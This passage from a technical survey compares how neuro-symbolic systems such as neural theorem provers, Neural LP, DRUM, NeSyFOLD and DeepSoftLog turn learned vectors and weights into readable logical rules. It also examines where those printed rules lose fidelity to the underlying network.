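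The NTP already prints similar information. Rocktäschel's rule confidence γ is the similarity between the learned vector and the printed name at the blank where they match worst. If a fact's predicate has similarity s to the printed name, then by the triangle inequality for distances, its similarity to the learned vector lies between s·γ and s/γ.

Suppose a model accepts scores of at least 0.5. For the Countries rule, which has a confidence of 0.90, the reader is in doubt only when s is between 0.45 and 0.56. For the neighbour rule, which has a confidence of 0.63, the range of doubt is 0.32 to 0.79.

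If the program prints every known runner-up name whose similarity to p exceeds the threshold, the reader knows exactly which names match. The list is manageable for relations, since Kinship has 26 predicates and UMLS has 49. For a vocabulary of two million words, the program could list only those that occur in the user's data. The list can't cover words added later, but δ gives limits for any word that has a vector.

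### Losses that no angle can measure

The translation also loses information when every name is exact. For example, the program has to reduce the strength of each condition to yes or no. In the bird experiments of Baugh and colleagues, this step caused nearly all of the damage.

Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) avoid the problem with TT-Sparse, a building block for networks whose nodes are truth tables. Each node learns to select a limited number of inputs. The selection is all-or-nothing when the network computes its output, but the gradient calculation treats it as gradual, a technique called straight-through estimation. Because each node reads only a few inputs, a program can list the node's output for every combination of them and convert the list into an exact rule.

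A node with five yes-or-no inputs has 32 possible input combinations. If the node is true only when fever, contact and at least two of three minor symptoms are present, four combinations make it true, and the table lists all four. A node with 20 inputs would have over a million combinations, so the limit on inputs is essential.

The translation also loses the number of matches, because an ordinary Datalog rule can't distinguish one infected contact from two. Tena Cucala and colleagues point out that adding arithmetic and functions such as counting to Datalog would solve this but drastically change its computational properties. Wang and colleagues use inequalities instead. The count is lost more because of the choice of Datalog than because counts are hard to read. A Datalog rule that counts to 11 is very long, but "at least 11 contacts have the diagnosis" is easy to understand.

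Proofs that bypass the learned rules do not appear in the printout. When de Jong and Sha increased the number of constants from 50 to 800, the NTP's ROC-AUC for rules with two one-place conditions rose from 0.71 to 0.81, but recall of the planted rule rose only from 0 to 0.02. The extra data apparently improved only the direct matches between predicates. A prover could record whether the best proof of each prediction used a learned rule. The share of predictions whose best proof used one would be an upper limit on the share that the printed rules explain.

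### Names for things the network invented

An invented predicate has no name to recover, so someone has to supply one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review, describes how a framework called NeSyFOLD does this for convolutional networks, which scan a picture with many small filters.

NeSyFOLD records which filters in the last convolutional layer respond strongly to each training picture, using a cutoff for each filter based on the mean and standard deviation of its responses. A separate program then learns rules from the resulting table of 0s and 1s. The raw rules refer to filters by number. For example, one classifies a picture as a kitchen if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not.

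NeSyFOLD also uses nearest-name decoding, but it compares areas of a picture instead of vectors. To name a filter, it takes the pictures that activate the filter most and compares the areas the filter responds to with objects outlined by hand. The filter gets the name of the object with the greatest overlap, which is the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. If the filter's area and a bed each cover 100 pixels and share 40, the overlap is 40/160 = 0.25. The filter can then be named "bed" even if a pillow has an overlap of 0.24, and the pillow won't appear in the printed rule.

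Sawant and Krejčí's review also covers a training method, Elite BackProp, that lets only a few filters respond strongly to each class. Converting the filters' responses to 0s and 1s then loses less information, and the rule sets are often more than 60% smaller with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. The review doesn't grade the quality of the studies it covers, so this figure is only as reliable as the original experiments.

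A related framework, NeSyViT, extracts rules from vision transformers and tries them from top to bottom, so a reader who sees one rule without the earlier ones can misunderstand it. For example, one rule classifies a picture as a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. Read alone, this rule would also classify a photograph of a beach as a bathroom, but earlier rules have presumably dealt with most other places.

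### Several predicates printed as one

In some systems, a single condition is a weighted blend of named predicates. GLIDR uses such blends, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that its results generally need not match those of any particular rule. The printed rule loses less when training has concentrated the weight in each condition on one predicate.

Neural LP and DRUM multiply the weights of a rule's conditions, so small amounts of blending compound quickly. Suppose the strongest predicate in each of three conditions has a weight of 0.55. The rule made from these predicates has only 0.55³ ≈ 17% of the total weight, even though each predicate has most of the weight in its own condition. The other 83% belongs to rules that replace at least one of the three predicates.

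### What a match threshold contributes

A match threshold makes matching reproducible. Two people who apply person>0.6 to the same word list with the same learned vector will get the same words. The condition therefore has a definite extension (the set of things it applies to), while "similar to a person" has none until someone chooses a cutoff.

The threshold doesn't give the condition a meaning. If "joe" has a similarity of 0.62 and "dog" has 0.64, no threshold can admit "joe" and exclude "dog". Two words that match the same condition may also be very dissimilar to each other. We have to check which words match at a threshold of 0.6 to decide whether "person" is an accurate name for the set.

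The threshold also doesn't ensure that the rule agrees with the model. Agreement is guaranteed only if the network applies the same cutoff to the same vector, and Cetoli's printed training equation doesn't enforce the cutoff. Thresholds on whole rules have a similar limit. In Neural LP, the printed rules are sound if the extraction threshold is suitable, but they can still miss most of the model's predictions.

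In *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*, a rule that passes the precision cutoff can still misdescribe the weights it came from, because the cutoff only tests rules against known facts. The cutoff also affects training, since every few rounds DFOL stores the weights of the rules that passed and builds on them.

### The systems side by side

In the table, "weights only" means that the rules consist of weights on predicates or conditions, with no learned vector for each predicate.

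| System | Stored as vectors | Source of the printed names | Thresholds and who sets them | What the printout loses | Guarantee or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetoli's reasoner | Nodes and relations | Presumably the nearest word | Match: training, with a minimum of 0.6 | Distance between vector and word | Two toy examples |
| NTP | Predicates and constants | Nearest known predicate | None | Other matching names, proofs without rules | Confidence as a limit on proof scores; planted rules |
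| Campero and colleagues' network | Known and auxiliary predicates | Nearest symbol | None | Meaning of auxiliary predicates | Very low error, which keeps vectors close to symbols |
| ∂ILP | Weights only | Data; placeholders for invented predicates | Extraction: designers, at 0.1 | Rules with low probability | Exact if each predicate's definition has all the probability |
| NLProlog | Phrases and names | The text itself, in printed proofs | Match: user | Whatever else the rule would match | Comparison with a version without rules |
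| DeepSoftLog | Symbols that the programmer chooses | The program's own symbols | None | Nothing, if the printout lists every match | Exact translation into ProbLog |
| Tensor Logic | Objects | The programmer's equations | Match: fixed at ½ | Noise and similarities between objects | Almost certain agreement with Datalog for long random vectors and regular clean-up |
| SoftReason | Predicates | No printed rules | None | All the weights | Accuracy of answers |
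| Neural LP | Weights only | Data | Prediction and extraction: user | Number of matches, sums of weak rules | Sound if the extraction threshold is high enough |
| DRUM | Weights only | Data | Prediction and extraction: user | Number of matches, sums of weak rules | As for Neural LP; exact rules for one fixed dataset |
| max-Neural-LP and MMDRUM | Weights only | Data | Prediction and extraction: user, at the same value | None of the predictions | Faithful |
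| GLIDR | Weights only | Data | Extraction: designers, as a share of the weight | Blends of predicates | Accuracy of the extracted rules |
| Graph networks that take the maximum, without negative weights | Facts about each node | One vector entry per predicate | Prediction: user | None of the predictions, if extraction finishes | Faithful |
| DFOL | Weights only | Data | Extraction: 21 fixed values; precision: designers | Strength of each condition | Precision on known facts |
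| Neural DNF models | Weights only | Data | Extraction: chosen by its effect on performance | Strength of each condition | Exact for "and" nodes after splitting |
| *Logic of Hypotheses* | Weights only | The designer's formula | Rounding: fixed at 0.5 | None of the answers | Same answer as the network unless a value is exactly 0.5 |

Most of the exact guarantees belong to systems that don't learn a vector for each predicate. The graph networks do use vectors, but each entry of the input and output vectors stands for one named predicate, so there is nothing to decode. The exception is DeepSoftLog, which can learn predicate vectors and still has an exact translation, because the translation lists every match with its probability instead of choosing a name for each vector.

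### Summarising behaviour and describing computation

Printed rules can match a network's predictions exactly without describing how the network computes them. Sawant and Krejčí distinguish mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the steps that a network carries out, from rule extraction, which often only tests whether a compact set of rules can summarise the network's behaviour. In many cases, the extracted rules approximate the boundary between the network's possible answers. They consider the two approaches complementary.

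The rules may not describe the original network. NeSyViT replaces the transformer's final classification layer with a new layer trained to produce outputs close to 0 or 1. The rules use those outputs, so they are evidence about the altered model.

A readable substitute can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Sawant and Krejčí discuss transcoders, networks trained to reproduce what one layer of a language model does, using parts that are easier to interpret. They credit the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with warning that a transcoder may rely on shortcuts or memorised cases. It may then fail on unfamiliar data, even if it was accurate before.

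One proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, also penalises differences in how the two outputs respond to small changes in the input. For example, the functions x and x³ are equal at −1, 0 and 1, so comparing their outputs at those points can't distinguish them, but their slopes at 0 are 1 and 0. This is a stronger test, but it still compares only input-output behaviour, and two mechanisms can have the same slopes everywhere and work differently inside.

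A faithful set of Datalog rules doesn't have the problem with unfamiliar data, because it agrees with the network on every dataset. But it can leave out how the network reaches its answers. For example, the graph network that recommends a test at a score of 0.8 has an equivalent rule that requires a fever and an infected contact. If an engineer raises the weight on fever from 0.6 to 1.0, a fever alone scores 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the infected contact is no longer necessary. Nobody could predict this from the rule, because it doesn't contain the weights. The rule is enough for a doctor who wants to know when the network recommends a test, but an engineer who wants to adjust the network needs the formula.

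The NTP has nearly the opposite problem. Rocktäschel emphasises that its reasoning steps are explicit and that only the matching of symbols uses vectors. A learned rule is therefore a working part of the prover, and the printed version approximates it. Even a complete list of these rules can be a poor summary of the predictions, because many proofs may not use them.

For Neural LP, both kinds of description exist. Yang and colleagues present their extracted rules as a way of visualising the model. Tena Cucala and colleagues reconstruct the computation itself as weighted rules with an auxiliary predicate for each step, such as

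```
u₂(x, z) ← R(x, y) ∧ u₁(y, z)
```

where R is a known relation. Every match of a rule adds to the score of its conclusion. For a model with 237 relations and up to three conditions per chain, this takes 1,427 weighted rules per conclusion, whereas writing out every possible chain would take about 13.4 million. The short version follows the network step by step, but a reader has to do the arithmetic, and u₁ and u₂ have no everyday meaning. Describing the computation has brought back the problem of invented predicates.

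Changing a network can show whether a printed rule plays any part in its predictions. Sawant and Krejčí argue that if an internal part causes a behaviour, altering that part should change the behaviour predictably. For a rule learner, one can delete a rule and check whether the predictions it supposedly explains disappear. Weber and colleagues similarly removed all the rules from NLProlog, and its accuracy didn't change on two of the five datasets.
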